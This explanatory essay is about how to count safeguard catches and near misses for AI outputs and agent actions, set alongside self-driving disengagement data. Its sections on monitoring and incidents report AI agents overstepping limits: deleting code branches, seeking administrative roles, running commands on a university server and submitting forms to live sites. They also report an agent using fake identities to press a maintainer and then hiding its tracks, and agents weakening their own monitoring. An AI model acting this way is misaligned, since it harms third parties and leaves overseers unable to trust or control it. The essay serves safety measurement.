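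Waymo applied the method on a larger scale in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, published in October 2020. The study covered 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo drove nearly all of them in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel, and 65,000 without one. It counted every contact with another vehicle, person or object, however slight, and every contact that its simulations predicted would have happened if the operator had not taken over. There were 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones.

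There was about one actual contact per 340,000 miles. Including the simulated contacts, the rate was about one per 130,000 miles, so operators prevented roughly three-fifths of the contacts. Waymo expected none of the 47 actual and simulated contacts to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, although eight set off an airbag or would have been expected to. It attributed nearly all of them at least partly to mistakes by other road users. Waymo ran the simulations itself, on its own software, and outsiders could not rerun them.

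In 2021 Waymo tested its software in simulated reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes that had happened in and around Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent of collisions when it replaced the other driver.

More recent studies focus on cars with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo researchers compared the cars' crash rates over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers in the same cities, and in 2025 estimated that the cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. These cars have no test driver who can take over, so the researchers had no takeovers to simulate. But crash counts don't include near misses.

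### What the other drivers would have done

The simulation also has to predict how everyone else would have behaved. The recording shows how other people reacted to a car whose test driver had taken over, and they might have reacted differently to a car that carried on.

Consider an invented case. A test car begins a left turn in front of an oncoming car, which is 32 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph). The test driver cancels the turn. In the simulation the test car continues and gets stuck across the lane, so the result depends on the oncoming driver. If that driver takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance in metres is

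15*t* + 15² / (2 × 6) = 15*t* + 18.75

| Assumption about the oncoming driver | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts in 0.75 seconds | 30 m | Stops 2 metres short |
| Reacts in 1.5 seconds | 41.25 m | Hits the test car at about 24 mph |
| Doesn't react | None | Hits the test car at 34 mph |

The takeover prevented a crash unless the other driver would have reacted within 0.88 seconds. A company that always assumes other drivers are alert will underestimate how many crashes its test drivers prevented, and one that assumes other drivers never react will overestimate it. Waymo's 2020 study used models of how people try to avoid collisions, so some of the takeovers it counted as harmless may have depended on another driver braking in time.

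A more accurate method would be to run each case with many reaction times and record the probability of a crash. If three drivers in ten would take longer than 0.88 seconds, the takeover removed a 30 percent chance of a crash.

### When the test driver does not take over

Post-takeover simulation does not cover cases in which a driver should have taken over and did not. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. The test driver was looking down at a phone until about a second before the impact.

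The Board found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. It also blamed Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and it rarely reviewed footage from the driver-facing camera.

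Uber had also turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking switched on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Because Volvo varied her movements, the result depends much less on one guess about what she would have done.

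A disengagement count cannot reveal a driver's inattention before someone is hurt. If a driver is looking at a phone when the car makes a mistake and nobody happens to be in the way, the mistake goes uncaught, causes no harm, and leaves the company no takeover to report. A driver who never takes over therefore has a perfect record, even if the car made mistakes. To find these lapses, a company has to check on the drivers themselves, for example by reviewing camera footage from ordinary trips.

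### From test drivers to command reviewers

The same problems arise when a person reviews an AI agent's commands. The number of rejections depends on how cautious the reviewer is, and a company can lower it by telling reviewers to approve anything not clearly dangerous. Reviewers can also become complacent after hundreds of safe commands. A company can run a rejected command on an isolated copy of the system, much as Google and Waymo replayed takeovers. This may be easier than simulating a road, because a copy of a database behaves much more predictably than an oncoming driver. But the company must still make assumptions about people, such as whether an engineer would have noticed a deletion in time to reverse it.

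A test driver has to notice the danger unprompted and act within seconds, whereas someone reviewing an agent's commands gets a request, and the command waits for an answer. The reviewer may still find the danger harder to see, because a command that deletes a live database can look like one that deletes an old copy. Each approval also leaves a record, so a company can check a sample of approved commands for dangerous ones that the reviewer missed. Disengagement reports contain nothing comparable. If the company instead lets the agent run freely and asks someone to watch and interrupt it, that person's job is much closer to the test driver's, and a missed danger may leave no record of a decision.

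## Blocked AI outputs and rejected agent commands

A chatbot request or an agent's command can pass through half a dozen safeguards, each leaving a different record for different people, whereas a test driver's takeover leaves one record, kept by one company. Counting how often these safeguards work requires first knowing what each one records.

### What each layer records

Developers train chatbots to decline dangerous requests, so one barrier is the model's own refusal. The reply is the only record of that refusal, and the developer finds out about it only by searching conversations.

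Classifiers leave more evidence of a block, whether they read the request or the reply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5. When they block one, the user may get an answer from a less capable model instead. According to a company statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, users see every such switch, and businesses that build on the model receive a reason for each refusal.

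One set of these safeguards, which limited help with building advanced language models, was at first invisible to users. Anthropic's reason was that people can probe a safeguard they can see. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised in June 2026 and made the blocks visible. Users can't complain about a block they can't see, and complaints help a developer find false positives.

Account monitoring looks for patterns in a user's requests over days or weeks and flags them for the developer's safety staff. The user may not find out unless the company acts on the flag.

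Agents have further layers of safeguards. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the permission rules for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent can read files and edit those inside the user's project without further checks, but most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, need approval. Originally, the default was to ask the user. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans to "auto mode", in which a classifier decides instead.

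The last layer is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. OpenAI (2026) runs its own coding agent, Codex, in one. Its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The logs can include users' prompts, approval decisions, the results of each action and every connection the policy allowed or denied.

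| Layer | Demand | Trace | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's refusal | A user asks for something dangerous | The reply | The user |
| Classifier | A dangerous request or reply | A flag, and a block or a switch to another model | The developer, and the user if the block is visible |
| Account monitoring | A dangerous pattern in one account | A flag on the account | The developer's safety staff |
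| Permission rules | An agent attempts an action that the rules forbid or restrict | A denial or a request for approval | The user, and a security team that collects logs |
| Review by a person or classifier | A dangerous action awaits approval | An approval or rejection | The user, and a security team that collects logs |
| Sandbox | An action would do harm outside the sandbox | A denied connection or file access, or nothing | The user, and a security team that collects logs |

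The sandbox can leave no record of preventing harm because it often does so without taking any action. Suppose the agent whose command was refused had instead been working in a sandbox that held only a copy of the customer database. It would have deleted the copy, the real data would have survived, and no alarm would have sounded, because the sandbox permits deletions inside it. The company could discover that the sandbox had prevented harm only by searching the commands that ran.

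OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the manual for a feature in which a second agent reviews Codex's requests to leave the sandbox, says that review transcripts are stored in a folder on the user's own computer by default. A security team sees them only if it arranges to collect them.

### When a refusal is a barrier

A chatbot's refusal fits the definition of a barrier because the danger comes from the user and the developer trained the model to stop it. When an agent considers deleting the live database and decides against it, the danger comes from the model itself. The agent is working properly, much as a tank's ordinary controls keep the level in range. If a company counted such decisions as catches, its total would include every mistake the agent avoided.

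It therefore makes sense to count refusals only when the danger comes from outside. This includes users' requests and prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions meant to hijack the agent.

Refusals also need a separate column from classifier blocks. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. With auto mode on, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, which is fewer than one in 720. The models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of the result, so the test gives little evidence about what auto mode added.

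### What to count as one demand

Suppose that in one month a user asks a chatbot for the same weapon instructions a hundred times, and the classifier blocks 99 of the replies and misses one. Ten other users ask once each, and the classifier blocks eight of those replies. The classifier failed on three of 110 demands, or 2.7 percent, if each request counts as a demand, and on three of eleven, or 27 percent, if each person does.

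The second figure is closer to what matters, because the persistent user needs the instructions only once. The hundred requests are also not independent tests of the classifier, since the same person keeps asking for the same thing.

A company can count all of one person's or one agent's attempts at one dangerous result as a single demand on each barrier they meet. For a chatbot, the demand ends when the user has gone a set time, say a day, without asking again. For an agent, it ends with the task. The process industry counts leaks in a similar way, with a second release beginning only after the first has ended. A request for a different weapon is a new demand, and so is an agent's attempt to upload a password after failing to delete a database. The one-day limit is arbitrary, but a company that always uses the same period can compare one month with the next.

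By this rule, the hundred requests count as one failed demand on the classifier and one demand on account monitoring, which should have reacted to the pattern long before the hundredth request.

The rule matters even more for agents than for people, because developers build retries into agents. When Anthropic's classifier denies an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Control returns to the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. An agent confused about one task could therefore add twenty denials to a log. A company that counted each denial as harm averted would report twenty catches when at most a few harms were possible.

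When repeated tries count as one demand, a barrier's failure rate depends on how persistent its users are. This reflects a real risk, because a classifier is more likely to let something through when users keep trying. Engineers comparing two versions of a classifier still need the failure rate per request, so the record of each demand should include the number of tries.

The larger difficulty is linking related attempts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company cannot reliably group requests into sessions when they arrive through its public API, the interface that other firms' software uses to access its models. For that traffic, a developer can report only requests, not sessions, and should say so.

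### Replies that stop halfway

Many chatbots display a reply while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a single flag blocks the rest of the reply, but the user may already have read the first part.

In one of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic count the classifier as successful if it flags the exchange at any point. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. A stricter rule would grade the text that reached the user by the same standard as a complete reply. Under this rule, the classifier worked if the user saw only an introduction with no usable detail, but failed if the user already had the essential steps, although it may still have reduced the harm.

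### False positives outnumber catches

In a test on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the auto mode classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless actions. In another test, it missed 17 percent of dangerous actions. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, then among 100,000 actions the classifier would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so only about 2 percent of its blocks would be caught events.

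The count of blocks also depends on how broadly the developer chooses to block. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all questions about biology. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. That may be reasonable, but the count then mostly reflects how many people ask about biology. To estimate the number of real demands, a developer has to check a random sample of blocks against the classifier's written purpose.

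### Published block rates

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's first paper on this type of classifier, reports that adding the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or 19 more refusals. Cunningham and colleagues tested a later system in a shadow deployment, where a classifier usually scores live traffic without affecting users. The system flagged 0.05 percent of queries in Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026.

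Cunningham and colleagues call the new figure substantially lower than the 2025 one, but the 2025 figure is a percentage of conversations and the new one is a percentage of queries. If a typical conversation has five queries, and the flags fall in different conversations, then 0.05 percent of queries is 0.25 percent of conversations, and most of the apparent improvement would disappear. Their own version of the 2025 design flagged 0.073 percent of queries, about a fifth of the 2025 figure. This also suggests that the unit matters, although they may have improved the classifiers as well.

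The stage at which a developer counts events matters even more. The newer system first runs a lightweight check on all traffic, which sent about 5.5 percent of it to a second, more thorough classifier. A log of first-stage flags would contain about 110 times as many events as a log of refusals.

These rates combine dangerous and harmless requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in low rates because they mean fewer frustrated customers. A low rate is good news about false positives only if the classifier also stops most of the requests it should.

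### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission requests. In August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would replace these requests by default, it put the figure at 97 percent and interpreted this as a sign that many users approve requests without thinking.

The 97 percent approval rate alone doesn't prove that. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would reject only those and approve 99.9 percent. Users who approve 97 percent reject 300 requests, perhaps often because the agent misunderstood the task. If they rejected requests without regard to danger, they would catch an average of 0.3 of the ten dangerous ones.

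One would also expect high approval rates when little is at stake. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy used Claude to classify 998,481 actions from the public API, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. However, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before it starts work.

The rate also leaves out everyone who has switched the requests off. According to the August announcement, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. The autonomy study found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic suggests that they have changed from approving each step to watching and intervening. But users most often interrupted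 to supply missing context or corrections, or to stop an agent that was slow or excessive, so the number of interruptions doesn't measure dangers caught either.

### A reviewer who rarely rejects

Measuring reviewers properly requires knowing which commands were dangerous. Anthropic paid a research vendor to recruit 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic's classifier then judged the same commands.

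| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the planted commands, and the classifier caught 89 percent. Testers rejected about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more requests. The hypothetical distracted reviewer, who rejects one dangerous command in twenty, is therefore realistic.

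Such testers would add little if they reviewed only what the classifier let through. They rejected 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 percent of those it missed. Six commands are too few for a firm conclusion, but a common cause would produce this pattern, for instance if some dangerous commands look routine to both people and software.

The study may exaggerate how careless real users are. The testers were working on someone else's code in a test environment, where a bad command would not have affected them. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic was also promoting the alternative.

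Even if real users are twice as good as these testers, they are a weak barrier, and a log of rejections would not show that. It would list the 143 dangerous commands that people stopped, which looks like strong evidence that review works, but the 910 they approved would go unnoticed among the ordinary approvals. A catch by a tester is largely luck, like the distracted reviewer's. It saves the database that day but leaves the company just as exposed to the next command.

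### How often automated checks miss

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested their automated reviewers on actions they considered dangerous. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's results.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Reviewer | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions by agents at Anthropic | Anthropic's classifier | 17% |
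| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Anthropic's classifier | 5.7% |
| 1,053 planted commands | Anthropic's classifier | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | Anthropic's classifier, after changes | 7% |
| Synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | OpenAI's Auto-review | 9.7% |
| Synthetic prompt injections | OpenAI's Auto-review | 0.7% |

The first row has the fewest cases but is the only one built from real behaviour. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore omits dangerous actions that everyone overlooked, and the classifier might do worse on those. The 17 percent miss rate is partly the result of a design choice. The classifier's fast first stage missed only 6.6 percent of the 52 actions but wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary ones. A slower second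 stage cut the wrong blocks to 0.4 percent but let more dangerous actions through.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, supplied the attacks in the fourth row. The classifier missed 12 percent of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 percent afterwards. Anthropic had already studied some of these attacks, but on a set it had never seen, the strengthened classifier still caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version missed. Anthropic warns that the 7 percent should not be read as a miss rate for ordinary use, because the attacks are more malicious than anything it expects from Claude unprompted. Independent researchers have also tested auto mode, and *Measuring the Permission Gate* reports a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic's on deliberately ambiguous cases.

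OpenAI's 0.7 percent miss rate depends on which injections the researchers count. It covers attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues include other categories, such as destructive deletions, the same reviewer's miss rate rises to 9.8 percent, though they consider most of the additional misses not serious enough to block.

Trębacz and colleagues also give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Auto-review therefore approved 99 percent of the actions it reviewed, and 99.93 percent of all actions went ahead without a denial. Trębacz and colleagues publish both figures as measures of usability. The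 figures don't measure safety, because the snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. From May to June 2026 it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade them. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4 percent in auto mode. These are percentages of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the two modes would have the same rate overall. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given the agent different work.

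### What monitoring of internal agents found

Both companies watch the coding agents that their own staff use. Anthropic logs misbehaviour, and its published examples involve agents that took more initiative than the user intended. One agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database.

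At least the first two actions went through, so the log isn't limited to blocked actions. Anthropic gives examples without totals, so no rate can be calculated.

Its August announcement describes three actions that auto mode stopped. One agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. Another tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. A third needed only to read billing data but tried to take on a role with full administrative control.

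All three are caught events, but the harm averted differs. The deletions would have destroyed work immediately unless another control had stopped them. The administrative role would have done no harm by itself, but it could have made a later mistake far more damaging.

OpenAI sorts alerts before anyone counts them. When security software reports unusual activity by Codex, an AI system reads the logs around the event, including the user's request and any approvals. The security team uses that analysis to separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from activity that needs action. This is a practical way to remove false positives, provided the team keeps the dismissed alerts, which are needed to measure how often the alarm is wrong.

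Such monitoring provides good evidence only about the systems it covers well. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments of its most advanced models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest. A low number of alerts from elsewhere would therefore have been weak evidence that little had gone wrong there. Monitoring can also fail where it is in place. According to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, the company disclosed on 20 October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened parts of the system that monitors them, so a lack of alarms may mean that the safeguard was not working.

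## Dangerous AI outputs and actions that harmed no one

Monitoring inside a company can stop an agent before its actions reach anyone else. In several cases between 2023 and 2026, a dangerous AI output or action did reach outsiders but, as far as anyone knows, caused them little or no harm. The reasons included a programmer's suspicion and a form with empty fields.

### A maintainer who refused the code

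The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

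In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and propose changes. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, has to approve each change. The agent researched the maintainers and used fake identities it had created to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

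For AISI this was an unplanned catch, because it had not arranged for the maintainer to watch its agents. The project could log the same refusal as a caught event, since reviewing proposed code is the maintainers' job. Both entries would be right, because the project's review worked when it was needed and AISI's own safeguards let the agent through. AISI can't count on the next target having such a careful reviewer, and it acknowledges that in several cases the margin was "narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

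On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and staff ended every run within an hour. The unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July, but AISI had built nothing to watch the evaluation as it ran. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Without those restrictions, it might not have used Tor, and the alert might have come later or not at all. The monitoring was a working barrier, but luck seems to have helped.

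### Why 10 runs in 122 is not a failure rate for products

Agents took unauthorised actions in about 8 percent of AISI's runs, but this does not show how often the same models would do so for customers. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, although some agents did so even when they had what they needed to solve the task legitimately.

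AISI should record that the classifiers were missing, just as a plant should record a bypassed interlock. But a classifier that was switched off provides no evidence of how often it fails when it is on.

A developer could get some of that evidence by running its classifiers on the transcripts and counting how many of the 19 actions they would have blocked. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during earlier tests, and the company said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this behaviour, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). That is plausible for basic hacking techniques, which cyber classifiers are meant to recognise. It is less obvious that the safeguards would block a friendly message from an invented programmer, and the claim needs a test for both kinds of action.

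The 8 percent figure also combines very different models. GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its actions in one of its 35 runs (3 percent), so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's, out of 43 (21 percent). Even those nine were not independent, because one agent left public instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI reports that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity, so counting them as 19 separate tests of GitHub's reviewers would overstate how thoroughly the reviewers were tested.

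### A false report and a planned boarding

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated among US forces claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes how the military had prepared to act on it.

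Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, a summary of CNN's reporting, describes how a Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on public information and classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Two sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely and discovered the error.

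Accounts of CNN's reporting call these people only "officials" and do not explain why they looked again. If US forces always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, this was a caught event, and the same check should take place next time. If one officer happened to have doubts, it was an unplanned catch. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets. That makes an unplanned catch more likely but does not prove it, because an ordinary review can find an AI error without any rule about AI. The event should stay unclassified until someone asks the officials.

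It is clearer which barriers failed. The analyst did not notice the mistake, and commanders treated the report as accurate. It was formatted like any other report, so its readers had little reason to suspect that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. The final check worked this one time, after every earlier barrier had failed.

The harm averted is harder to estimate. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but a boarding would have led to fighting only if the crew or the Chinese government had responded with force. The Maritime Executive thinks a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. The military had also launched aircraft and prepared boarding teams unnecessarily.

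The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports one source's claim that similar errors have appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. Others may have gone unnoticed, since a false report that never prompted an operation might never be rechecked, and analysts could still be relying on it.

### Forms sent to live websites

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had interacted with real websites in unintended ways, mostly during tests. A State Department spokesman said Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. All were incomplete, so the department did not process them.

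None of Anthropic's barriers stopped the applications from reaching the department. The requirement to complete the form stopped them there, but it exists to keep out unusable applications, not to detect invented applicants, so this was an unplanned catch. It was also a weak one, because the requirement would have let through an application with false details in every field. The next barrier would then probably have been a consular officer, and nobody learned whether the officer would have noticed the false details.

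Accounts differ on when the applications were submitted. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that a State Department official dated 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, in Greek, places all of them in 2026. If the official's dates are right, 19 applications went undiscovered for more than a year, and Anthropic could have taken the lack of complaints during that time as a sign that its test agents were staying where they were supposed to.

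Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two ways models submitted forms they should not have. One model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or it closed the copy by accident. Another, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. In the second case, the instruction was the barrier, and it depended on the model correctly predicting what a button would do. Anthropic did not name the agencies, so it is unclear which of its examples concern visas.

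In another case from the same disclosure, Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July 2026, claiming to have seen someone matching a description, although the web page described no suspect. The department's system flagged the tip as spam, so investigators never received it. For the department this was a caught event, because a spam filter exists to stop junk submissions. But the filter may have reacted to the name and contact fields, which the model had left blank, so a signed tip with the same invented sighting might have got through. Anthropic found the submission 72 days later and told the police nine days after that, a delay the department called "unacceptable".

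In the other case, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error while using a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw that let it run commands on the university's server, and nothing stopped it from using the flaw to finish its calculations. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal, but that is the company's judgment of its own models' effects on other people's systems.

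### A recipe that gave off toxic gas

In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave offered customers a chatbot that turned a list of leftovers into a recipe. The Guardian reported that August that one user entered water, bleach and ammonia, and the bot suggested mixing them into a refreshing drink. Bleach and ammonia give off toxic gas when mixed. Pak'nSave responded that a small minority of users had used the tool inappropriately and that it would keep improving its controls.

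The bot accepted cleaning products as ingredients and recommended the resulting mixture. The only remaining protections were a notice advising customers to use their own judgement and the customers' knowledge of chemistry.

Pak'nSave in effect replied that there was no real demand, because the user was testing the bot and did not intend to drink anything. As with the curious student's request for a nerve agent, whether that is right depends on the purpose of the controls. If Pak'nSave meant the controls to keep poisonous mixtures out of every recipe, because a child or a confused adult might enter the same list of ingredients, then the controls failed. The user's knowledge made harm very unlikely on this occasion, but it was not part of Pak'nSave's design.

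### Unused, or not known to have been used

The user who published the recipe evidently did not plan to drink it, but Pak'nSave could not know whether anyone else who received a dangerous suggestion planned to follow it. A developer can keep the request and the reply, but it usually can't see what the reader does next. The reader may forward the text to someone else or come back to it a year later. If someone is hurt, a hospital may record a chemical exposure without learning that a chatbot suggested the mixture. By contrast, staff who give penicillin to an allergic patient can watch for a reaction.

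When a developer would rarely learn of harm, a lack of reports is weak evidence that no one was hurt. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a dangerous reply hurt someone, and that the developer would hear of such an injury one time in ten. If it hears nothing, the chance falls only to about 4.5 percent. If it would hear nine times in ten, hearing nothing lowers the chance to about 0.5 percent. A company that reports "no known harm" should also explain how it would have learned of any harm.

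Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. Anthropic found three unauthorised intrusions by scanning roughly 141,000 test transcripts, but the scan overlooked a separate batch. A fourth intrusion, from January 2026, was found later, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. In a passage that Willison quotes, AISI appropriately qualifies its claim, saying that no real-world harm resulted "to the best of our knowledge".

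AISI's conclusion is also better supported for some actions than for others. The refused code never entered the project, so it could not cause harm that way. But the agent also sent strangers messages and files designed to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code, and it tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems. One member of the public suspected the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI has since worked with GitHub to remove what the agents left behind and has contacted others who were affected, but someone could have kept a copy without telling anyone.

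### Recording an unknown outcome

An incident log therefore needs a separate value for an unknown outcome, whatever the law requires a company to report. "No harm" should mean someone has checked the people or systems at risk, or has found a fact that rules harm out, such as the refusal of the code. Every other outcome should be logged as unknown, with a note of what the investigators searched and when. They can revise the entry later.

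The invented unused answer was harmless only because the example stipulates that the user never acted on it. A real developer would know little more than that the classifier had let the weapon instructions through, so it would have to record the event as uncaught with an unknown outcome, rather than uncaught and harmless. It could record the classifier's failure immediately, because that is certain whatever the user did.

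The real cases would look like this:

| Event | What stopped it | Class | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code proposed to the project | The maintainer | Unplanned catch for AISI | No harm |
| Malicious messages and files sent to strangers | One recipient's caution; otherwise unclear | Unplanned catch in one case; the rest open | None found; partly unknown |
| False report about the Chinese ship | Officials, just before the boarding | Caught event or unplanned catch | No injuries; a wasted operation |
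| Visa applications | The requirement to complete the form | Unplanned catch | No harm reported |
| False police tip | The department's spam filter | Caught event for the police | No known harm |
| Commands run on the university's server | Nothing | Uncaught | Minimal, by Anthropic's account |
| The published Pak'nSave recipe | Nothing; the user was testing the bot | Uncaught harmless event | No harm |
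| Any other dangerous recipes from the bot | Not known | Not known | Unknown |

Recording unknown outcomes as harmless can make failures look much less dangerous than they are. Suppose 200 dangerous replies get past a classifier, and the developer follows up 20 of them and finds that one led to an injury. If it records the other 180 as harmless, the recorded injury rate is 0.5 percent, but the rate among the replies it followed up is 5 percent. If the developer knows nothing about the other 180, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 90.5 percent. The 5 percent figure is a reasonable estimate only if the 20 resemble the rest, which is doubtful if they are just the cases where the user answered an email.

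A developer can reduce the number of unknown outcomes by contacting people who received a dangerous reply. This should work fairly well for a bad recipe, because most customers would want the warning and have no reason to lie about what they cooked. It would work much worse for weapon instructions, because a user who intended to follow them would be the least likely to admit it, so those outcomes may stay unknown for years.

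## How people misread events that ended well

People can misread a log even when it records every outcome correctly. When they know that an event ended well, they tend to think better of the decisions behind it. Psychologists call this outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by the risk the decision-maker took. People also often take fewer precautions after a lucky escape.

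### One decision with two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked students to rate decisions whose odds they knew. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). The physician knew only the odds, so the outcome should not affect the rating.

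Twenty students each rated 15 medical decisions, with the matching versions spread far apart in the list. Successful versions scored 0.70 points higher on average. Students rated the success higher in 44 percent of the comparisons and the failure higher in 9 percent. The rest were ties, and many students said they had remembered an earlier answer and repeated it.

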